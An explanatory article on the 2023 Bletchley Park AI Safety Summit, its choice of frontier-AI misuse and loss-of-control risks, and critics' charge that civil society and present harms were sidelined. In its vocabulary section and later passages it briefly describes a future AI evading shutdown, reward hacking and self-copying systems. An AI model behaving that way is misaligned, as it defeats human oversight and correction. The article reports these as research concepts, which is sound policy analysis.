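# The 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: its focus on frontier AI and the charge that civil society was excluded

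## The summit and the dispute in outline

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government convened it at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A minister later told Parliament that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration there, a non-binding text on AI risks (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2024). Trade unions, human rights groups and digital-rights campaigners objected that the government had built the agenda around remote dangers and passed over harm that AI was already doing, excluded the people who suffer this harm, and let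 the companies that build the systems help set the rules. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners put this case to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter two days before the summit. Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the letter, announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

### The vocabulary

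The summit focused on frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In November 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and its rivals. The definition is relative, so a model no longer qualifies once better ones have overtaken it. Narrow AI does one job, such as scoring loan applications or ranking job candidates. Officials allowed for some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but not for everyday ones. Much of what the critics complained about comes from those everyday systems, so by choosing frontier AI, officials had already decided in large part which harms the summit would address.

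The government picked out two risks within that field. One is misuse, where a person or group uses AI to do serious harm. A typical case is an attacker with little training who gets a model's help in designing a biological weapon. According to the chair's account in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants at the summit's roundtable on misuse thought that models of GPT-4's class made such attacks slightly easier, and expected the danger to grow as models improved.

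Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an advanced system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, has a section on each of two routes to this. In the first, people might hand over more and more decisions to systems whose aims do not match theirs. The law firm Wiggin's digest of the paper repeats the example of a medical algorithm that misdiagnoses patients but stays in use because it still performs at least as well as the alternative. In the second, a future system might itself act to reduce human control, for example by evading an attempt to switch it off. This was a forecast in 2023, and participants at the roundtable on loss of control noted that the systems of the time waited for human prompts and generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time.

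Misuse and loss of control are ways in which harm might come about, while the terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" refer to its scale. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity's survival is at stake. An engineered pathogen that killed tens of millions of people would qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and the usual AI example is a permanent loss of control. The UK government described something close to an existential risk when, introducing its new institute for testing advanced models, it reported some experts' fear of "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The open letter used "existential risks" loosely, for the summit's whole focus, which included misuse risks that are not existential, such as a criminal using a model to help break into a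 hospital's network.

Present harms come from AI systems already in use, as when an employer's software dismisses a worker or a lender's model marks down an applicant because of a postcode. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American, list wrongful arrests, wage theft through algorithmic management, and deepfake pornography. Deepfake pornography is also a form of misuse, so the categories overlap. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it singles out.

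Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions. The summit's own lists also put universities and research institutes under this heading. A government using the broader definition will disagree with a trade union using the narrower one about how much of civil society attended.

### Two traditions

The dispute over the summit reflected an older one between two groups of researchers and campaigners. One group works on fairness, rights and accountability, usually under the name AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers mostly examine systems in use. If a hiring tool marks down women, they examine the employer and the past decisions used to train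 the tool before they look for a bug. They ask whose values a system reflects and who can challenge its decisions. They favour regulation, institutional oversight and giving the people affected a say in design.

The other group works on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, a field known as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that the effects of superintelligent AI could be so extreme, good or bad, that research on aligning it with human aims must come before it is built. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into an engineering agenda. One of its problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is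 how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 per cent of co-authorship links stayed within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and classed 95.4 per cent of them as disengaged from the other field. That figure calls for some caution because a language model did the scoring, the researchers' own first-pass scores agreed with it only loosely, and a paper on, say, the robustness of a robot controller has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. Outright hostility was rare in the papers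 and appeared instead in open letters and the press. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing, but only about 1.5 per cent of them did so.

The two camps also agreed on more than the public row suggested. Bristow and colleagues note that both think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and both want binding rules. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter in which ten civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for legal duties on the developers of general-purpose AI (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Six months later, researchers on the rights side, from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed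 AI Research Institute (DAIR) and elsewhere, made much the same demand, arguing that nobody can fix a general-purpose model's flaws only at the point of use. Access Now and AI Now later signed the open letter against the Bletchley summit.

A different letter wrecked relations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models credited to Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited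 their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru had her own reasons for distrusting the industry, because Google had dismissed her abruptly and very publicly before she founded DAIR, as Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* recounts.

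On 30 May, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their names gave the warning weight but also gave critics a reason to suspect it, because the heads of the leading companies were describing their own products as powerful enough to end the world. That suspicion is harder to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor and one of the founders of the field, who also signed.

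Members of the safety camp also complained that opponents answered them with words like "fetish" and "alarmism" instead of arguments. Some thought that working only on algorithmic harms was like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues trace the disagreement to a question of fact: safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI agents beyond human control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. A second, independent disagreement is over whether attention and money spent on distant risks reduce what is left for present ones. The claim that they do, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", became the centre of the case against the summit.

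Many people belonged to neither camp, and Bristow and colleagues argue that the two-sided picture is a caricature. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, shared a statement in which an expert working group argued that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind were among the signatories.

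### UK policy in March 2023

Catastrophic risk had only a small place in British AI policy that spring. On 29 March the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Parliament with a white paper, a formal statement of the government's plans. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) ministers proposed no new legislation to begin with and no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, would apply five principles in their own fields:

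- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to legislate when Parliament had time, placing a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but said they would drop this plan if the voluntary version worked.

The British government planned to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That approach suits a credit-scoring tool, which the financial regulator can examine, but not a large language model, which may be used in search engines, medical devices and legal services. Ministers admitted that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover such a model. They still called specific action on these models "premature", fearing it would stifle innovation, and suggested only that developers might one day have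 to report models above a certain size. People in both traditions were then asking the EU to impose the duties on developers that the British government was declining to impose.

In the white paper, ministers illustrated the dangers of AI with six invented cases, including a pornographic deepfake, a lender whose biased model offers worse terms by race or gender, household devices that record private conversations, and AI-written disinformation. Most would have fitted in the critics' open letter. The paper mentioned existential risk in a box about a proposed central risk team, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers the team would monitor.

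By the autumn the emphasis had shifted, and officials were also using the white paper to justify the summit's scope. They wrote in the scope document that bias, misinformation and mass automation were best dealt with through existing processes, and for the UK they pointed to the work announced in the white paper. The strength of that argument depends on what regulators could do with non-binding principles. They could draw on some existing law, notably the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law, but ministers had conceded in March that the existing patchwork of laws "may not sufficiently address" the risks.

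### Three questions

Critics often made several complaints together. A single sentence of the open letter described the summit as a closed-door event, as too focused on speculation about frontier systems, and as concerned with products of the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. A person can accept one of these charges and reject the others. For example, a government could invite many trade unionists to a summit that discussed only bioweapons, or hold one on workplace surveillance and invite only the firms that sell the software.

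The published scope and the session records are both evidence of which risks the summit discussed. They may differ, because participants could have raised risks that the organisers left out of the scope.

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, called the summit's guest list "far from inclusive". The list of attendees shows who was there, but attending a roundtable does not prove influence over what governments then agree.

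Some critics charged that the agenda served the companies' interests. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said on the morning of the summit that it "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that many in civil society saw a takeover of AI safety by powerful companies. They feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. This is the hardest of the charges to test, because an agenda can suit a company that had no hand in writing it, and a danger can be real even if the people who warn of it stand to profit. Better evidence would show who proposed the scope, what the companies asked for, and whether they got lighter duties than they would otherwise have faced.

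## Why the government chose a summit on catastrophic risk, March to August 2023

### From adoption to danger, March to May

In March 2023 British AI policy focused on growth and everyday uses. By August officials were organising an international meeting on the dangers of the most advanced models. The first push came from outside government, in the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, a week before the white paper. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth among the British signatories. Three months after the letter, Sunak put Hogarth in charge of a government AI taskforce. Dragos Tudorache, one of the members steering the AI Act through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders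 Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the letter appeared, and that until then everyone in the UK had been "asleep at the wheel".

The government had created the taskforce to give Britain its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and to encourage businesses and public services to adopt them. The government's 24 April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gave it the money for infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Ministers hoped to make Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust that adoption would need. Matt Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired the government's research funding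 agency ARIA, was already advising Sunak on how to set the taskforce up.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, though the phrase came from a jointly agreed text rather than a speech of his own.

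Accounts differ on who brought up the idea of a summit. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME, for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, then invited them to a summit that Britain was planning for November. Ritchie and colleagues write that the chief executives argued that month that the UK could lead an international summit on AI governance. Both things may have happened. The difference matters to the charge that the companies set the agenda, because in the first account Sunak took the initiative and in the second the executives encouraged him to. Neither account dates from the time, and the joint statement mentions only that the UK was "well placed to lead" international discussion. TIME's sources also say Sunak asked why the three men had signed the extinction statement, which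 came out six days after the meeting. He may have heard about it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations. According to the New Statesman (2026), Hassabis briefed Sunak during 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

The Center for AI Safety released the statement on 30 May (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), and all three of Sunak's visitors had signed it. Sunak said people would be concerned by the reports and he wanted them to know the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He pointed to his meeting with the chief executives the week before, and said Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with the companies and other countries.

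### From announcement to appointments, June to August

Sunak made the summit public on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the previous week's warning that AI might endanger humanity. It described the subject as "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", a phrase that also covered other kinds of AI. Sunak said that day that he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). A few days later, at London Tech Week, he was asked whether he believed there was an existential risk. He first mentioned jobs and misuse, then systems that can do things their creators did not foresee, and only then risks "that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.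 In the same week he announced that the three laboratories would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce. He had publicly criticised a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus of his role. Less than eight weeks earlier, ministers had presented the taskforce as a way to spread AI. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Donelan told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

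On 10 August the government named two people to prepare the summit: Clifford, who knew the industry, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser and chief negotiator for the G7 and G20. The government now described the event more narrowly. In *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, it promised to consider the risks of AI "especially at the frontier of development", and added in a note to editors that this would be the first global AI safety summit focused on frontier systems. The law firm Akin Gump, in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), listed as open questions the date, the intended result, who in government was in charge, whether China could come and whether civil society would be included.

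Two weeks later the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* answered the first of these questions. The question about civil society went back further. In each of the four announcements from June to August, officials listed governments, companies and researchers or academics as participants. The words "civil society" appear once, in a quotation from Hassabis welcoming the plan. Campaigners had little reason that summer to think the government was considering them, although leaving them off these lists was not in itself a decision to exclude them.

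### The official case

Clifford gave the fullest statement of the government's reasons after the summit, on 8 November, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He began by saying that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had taken between 10 and 100 times that investment. He could think of no comparable moment in his twelve years of investing in new technology.

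More investment had so far produced more capable models, but neither the government nor the developers could say in advance what a new model would be able to do. Existing models had already surprised their creators. A company might be confident that its next model would be better in general but not know whether it could help someone make a pathogen. By default, the companies would also make these systems available to a very broad range of people. According to Clifford, Sunak's view that summer was that "we are in the calm before the storm".

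If nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and almost anyone can use it soon afterwards, some of those users may find ways to do great harm with it. Clifford called this a huge question of public safety and potentially of national security. He mentioned more briefly the "more catastrophic risks" of putting ever more social and economic processes under the control of AI systems. So his case was mostly about misuse and secondarily about loss of control, although the public argument over the summit tended to be about extinction.

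Clifford also explained why the companies could not handle this alone. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but it had no significant competitor then, and he expected heavy commercial pressure to move faster with the next version. He added that a private company would not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them. He had made a similar case before the summit in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, where he wrote that companies should not "mark their own homework". The article also mentioned a rumoured 100-fold increase in investment to come.

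Clifford told the committee that the risk from the models of 2023 was "relatively low", but he argued for meeting before the next generation arrived. This was a coherent reason for the summit's timing. It was a weaker reason for setting everyday harms aside, since a biased model also does more damage as more people rely on it. Clifford more or less accepted this. He told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, that AI might amplify existing risks until they became different in kind, and that he rejected the division into short-term and long-term dangers.

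Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, gave the more relevant explanation for the narrow focus. He told reporters, in an article carried by ITPro Today, that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. The OECD and the United Nations were also working on AI. But the G7's contribution that week was a voluntary code of conduct for companies, which offered no binding protection against discrimination. White was also speaking on the eve of the summit, some months after the government had settled on its subject.

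Clifford's forecast was right about the direction of AI progress and broadly right about its speed, though perhaps some months early. He told the committee that most industry observers expected the next models in the summer of 2024. By January 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. Two of TIME's sources said its test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant risks that were not already known. Soon afterwards, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, described models passing increasingly difficult tests in rapid succession over the previous three months, and experts who had dismissed the companies' claims becoming less sceptical. Models kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026. Clifford's figure of 10 to 100 times is harder to check because it starts from a rumour about what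 GPT-4 cost. Greater capability does not by itself show that the worst harms were close, but it weakens the objection that officials in 2023 were planning for machines that were still far off.

Clifford later gave a diplomatic reason for the hurry. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was a limited window to act, and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it when other plausible AI powers could not. China was one reason to act quickly. In late 2023 American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working, China "felt very behind", and Clifford found its officials and companies more willing to talk than anyone had expected. Within months Huawei's chips had begun to restore Chinese confidence. He was not sure that a summit in May 2024 would have produced even the "thin" global agreement reached at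 Bletchley.

This suggests another reason for choosing catastrophic risk. Governments that disagree about surveillance or free speech can still agree that nobody should get help with a biological weapon. Some of this explanation may be hindsight, because in June officials had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", and in August China's attendance was still in doubt. Ritchie and colleagues do support Clifford on one point, that Sunak's team believed an agreement without China would mean far less and held to this despite opposition within the Conservative Party.

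### Other explanations

Many observers thought the government had other motives, which it mentioned less often or not at all. The best documented of these is the wish for a diplomatic role after Brexit, which ministers wrote into their own announcements. They claimed in the government's June press release that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely", and described the country as third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China. The idea of a London summit also predated the alarm of 2023. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee proposed one in 2018, to be held by the end of 2019.

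The Lords, however, wanted a summit on the ethical use of AI, and they considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. So ambition explains why Britain wanted to host a summit, but not why it chose this topic. The EU was already well advanced with a law on AI and rights, so one can infer that a country looking for a role of its own had reason to choose a topic that nobody else had taken up. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, thought the attempt deserved credit. Before the summit he wrote *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he concluded that Sunak could justifiably point to some successes, including the attendance of Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen.

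There is much less evidence that Sunak was looking for a legacy. He had taken over from two prime ministers who left in disorder, he was deeply unpopular, and he had to face an election by January 2025. ITPro Today reported that the push on AI was widely viewed as image-building. This motive is inferred from his circumstances, and almost any initiative by an unpopular leader would invite the same inference. His language is also inconclusive. In June he avoided endorsing the word "existential", but in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), on 26 October, he quoted the extinction statement and warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

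The public record partly supports the case that Sunak was courting AI companies. Two days after meeting the laboratory heads, he met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and they discussed growth and Britain's ambition to be a science and technology superpower (UK government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023). Officials used the summit's announcement to advertise the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the decision by Palantir, an American data company, to base its European AI development in the UK. Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the world's top AI companies. Ministers clearly saw safety and investment as compatible. Critics went further, claiming that the purpose of talking about distant dangers was to spare the companies regulation in the present.

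The dates do not fit that claim well. Ministers had declined to regulate foundation models in the March white paper, before Sunak took up catastrophic risk, so they did not need the summit as a reason for holding back, though it may have helped them to keep doing so. What happened to the promise of access is better evidence of the companies' influence. According to TIME, officials first asked the laboratories for full access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property, and the laboratories refused to consider it. Officials found that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. The episode shows that the government's bargaining position was weak, but not that the companies picked the subject of the summit. The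 request for full access is also hard to square with the idea that Sunak's only aim was to please them.

The remaining explanation is the influence of advisers around Sunak with links to effective altruism. Many in that movement think preventing human extinction is among the best uses of money and careers, because all future lives depend on it. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico published *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The AI Now Institute later cited the article in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which argued that existential concerns had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI in that year's policy fights. Critics outside the left made the complaint too. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said "The weirdos have captured Westminster" in a polemic against effective altruism and several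 related movements.

Shortly before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens reported on individual advisers to the taskforce. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement's main grant-maker, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He was living with Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time. He later founded a research centre that became one of the taskforce's partners. David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce, had received more than $2 million from funders connected with the movement. The group also reported that Hassabis and his fellow DeepMind founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, and that Google had given millions of dollars to the institute of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who sat on the advisory board.

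These links are documented, but The Citizens inferred the influence from them, and the order of events counts against part of that inference. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told the committee that Hogarth built up the advisory board after he became chair. By then ministers had already announced the summit and given the taskforce its new emphasis on safety. Christiano and Krueger may well have affected what the taskforce studied, but their appointments seem to have resulted from the shift toward safety rather than caused it. Clifford is the more important case, because he was advising Sunak from April. But The Citizens found that he had a financial tie to the founders of DeepMind, which has more to do with corporate influence than with effective altruism. Hogarth had signed the pause letter before he became chair, so Sunak knew his views on AI risk.

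On money, the government said that Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. The Citizens replied that the same scrutiny should apply to everyone on the taskforce, and that the public should know how ministers had chosen them. On the wider charge, Mian told MPs that the split between civil-society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold". He added that the advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An intelligence chief has reasons unrelated to philosophy to worry about cyber attacks and biological weapons.

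Clifford told ChinaTalk that when he visited Beijing before the summit, the risks people there wanted to discuss closely resembled a list from an effective altruism forum, even including AI systems that copy themselves without human help. He did not know how much of the resemblance came from direct influence. But if people in Beijing had the same concerns, their presence in the British government is weak evidence that a few particular advisers introduced them.

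## How the scope was set, September and October 2023

### The introduction document

By the end of August 2023 the government had a venue and a broad subject, but it had not explained which risks it meant or what it wanted the meeting to achieve. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
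- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including how to test models and develop standards
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good

None of the objectives called for new law. Donelan launched what officials called formal engagement the same week, after meeting a group of civil-society organisations the week before. Officials said the objectives drew on this early consultation, but most outside groups first saw them as a finished list.

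The UK government's introduction document followed in the last week of September. It began with a wide definition of AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from one person to the whole world. A lender's biased model would count as a safety problem under that definition. Officials then narrowed the summit to the harms most likely to arise at the frontier, and chose misuse and loss of control. They illustrated misuse with biological attacks, cyber attacks and interference with critical systems, but gave loss of control a single vague clause and no example. Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that fears of criminals or terrorists causing mass destruction would dominate the discussion.

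The officials' own definition of safety included everyday harms, so they needed a separate reason for excluding those harms from the summit's scope. They wrote that they were leaving these harms to existing processes and did not mean to minimise them.

### The division-of-labour argument

Set out step by step, the government's reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI can cause many kinds of harm, and misinformation, bias and mass automation are among the serious ones.
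2. International bodies and national governments are already working on those three.
3. Misuse and loss of control at the frontier raise new problems that urgently need an international discussion.
4. A two-day meeting will achieve more if it does not repeat work under way elsewhere.
5. The summit should therefore concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

A summit can reasonably limit itself to frontier risks, just as a conference on nuclear safety can leave out road accidents. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, defended the choice in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China*, saying that Britain should not add to "an already crowded space" and that frontier risks were only one piece of a puzzle. His argument holds only if other bodies were dealing with the everyday harms and were not already covering frontier risks.

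Officials named four international efforts: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, cover fairness and human rights but are not binding. The Council of Europe was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights, which did not open for signature until September 2024. Although both bodies were working on the right harms, neither could yet offer a remedy to someone harmed by a biased system.

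The G7 example does not support the argument well. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the G7's 11 principles concerned advanced AI systems, and organisations were to mitigate risks and misuse, look for vulnerabilities, report incidents and invest in security. One measure, labelling AI-generated content, would help against misinformation. Most of the others overlapped with what the summit was about to discuss, and the principles did not cover ordinary hiring tools or credit-scoring models. The government was therefore duplicating some of the G7's work and relying on the G7 for other work that the G7 was not doing.

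CSIS listed nine countries that came to Bletchley but belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. This was a good reason to hold a new meeting on frontier AI, but it also meant that the nine governments had no seat in three of the main forums to which Britain was referring the everyday harms of AI. The United Nations includes all nine, but it set up its advisory body on AI only in late October.

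Officials did not mention the EU's AI Act in this passage, though it was the most substantial law on everyday harms. Negotiators were still meeting about it on 24 October, and it would not govern how British employers or police forces used AI on people in Britain.

For the UK itself, officials pointed to the March white paper. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported the reply of Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, that it "makes no regulatory changes". A month earlier, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found in their interim report of 31 August, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), that many regulators were already working on AI. They accepted that relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, but noted the white paper's admission that some had "limited capacity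 and access to AI expertise". They asked ministers to find out which regulators lacked money, staff or legal powers, and to bring forward a short AI bill in the King's Speech that November. Otherwise, they warned, Britain was unlikely to have new legislation before late 2025.

The King's Speech contained no AI bill, and Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee afterwards that she did not expect one in that session of Parliament. In early September the government had quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers in the later Labour government accepted the need for AI-specific legislation in January 2025, but they still focused on frontier AI, promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology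 Committee report* (2025)).

So the government could fairly say that everyday harms were being addressed elsewhere, but in 2023 those efforts offered little protection beyond what equality and data protection law already gave. Officials had claimed only that these harms were "best addressed" elsewhere, and had urged countries to work at pace in every forum. That claim holds up, but it does not explain why catastrophic risk deserved a prime minister's summit and a £100 million taskforce while discrimination got voluntary principles. The difference was in attention and money rather than law, since Britain had no binding rules for frontier models either.

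### The committee's alternative

The MPs had proposed a different agenda, recommending that discussion at the summit be based on all twelve challenges they had identified in governing AI: bias, privacy, misrepresentation (such as faked recordings), access to data, access to computing power, models whose results cannot be explained, open-source release, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and existential risk. Their committee was cross-party with a Conservative majority, and its chair, Greg Clark, was a former Conservative cabinet minister.

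Four days later, Donelan published objectives about frontier AI. According to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, the government formally replied to the committee on 16 November, two weeks after the summit ended.

The summit could have adopted the committee's list and still covered catastrophic risk, which was the twelfth item. The MPs thought that if the threat was possible, governments needed to protect national security against it. Several other items applied to both frontier and everyday AI. Liability, the question of whether a developer should answer for harm that others do with its model, arises for a bioweapon as much as for a biased loan decision. Access to computing power is also a frontier question, because few organisations can afford enough of it for the most advanced models. The list would have brought in ownership and legal responsibility, which the government's two risk categories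 left out. But covering twelve topics in two days would probably have made the discussion of each thinner.

The committee was more sceptical about advanced AI than Sunak's advisers were. Its members wrote that people should not view the technology "as a form of magic" and compared it to other tools that humans instruct. That judgment is much less convincing now that AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. The members also quoted Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, who made the distraction argument when she said that a focus on human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion.

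As the summit closed, Clark called it successful in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) and said the Bletchley Declaration had correctly identified potential risks. But he said existential risk from frontier AI was "just one of the 12" challenges and many of the others needed an urgent response. He mentioned bias, faked speech, the exposure of personal data and the open-source question.

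### The dispute over the word "frontier"

Some critics objected to the summit's central term as well as its scope. Infosecurity Magazine traced "frontier AI" to a white paper that OpenAI published on 6 July 2023. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as large models that are more capable than the most advanced existing ones.

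Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that same month and said it excluded existing models from governance, regulation and attention. Taken literally, the Forum's definition does exclude them, because no model on the market can exceed the best models on the market. A company could therefore support strict rules for frontier models that would apply to none of its current products.

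The government's definition differed by a couple of words. Its phrase "match or exceed" covered the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and officials later named all three. Strait's remark came about two months before the introduction document, and its point about existing models does not apply to the government's definition. Its point about a moving target still applies, because by the time a model drops out of the category it may be cheaper, more widely used and doing more harm.

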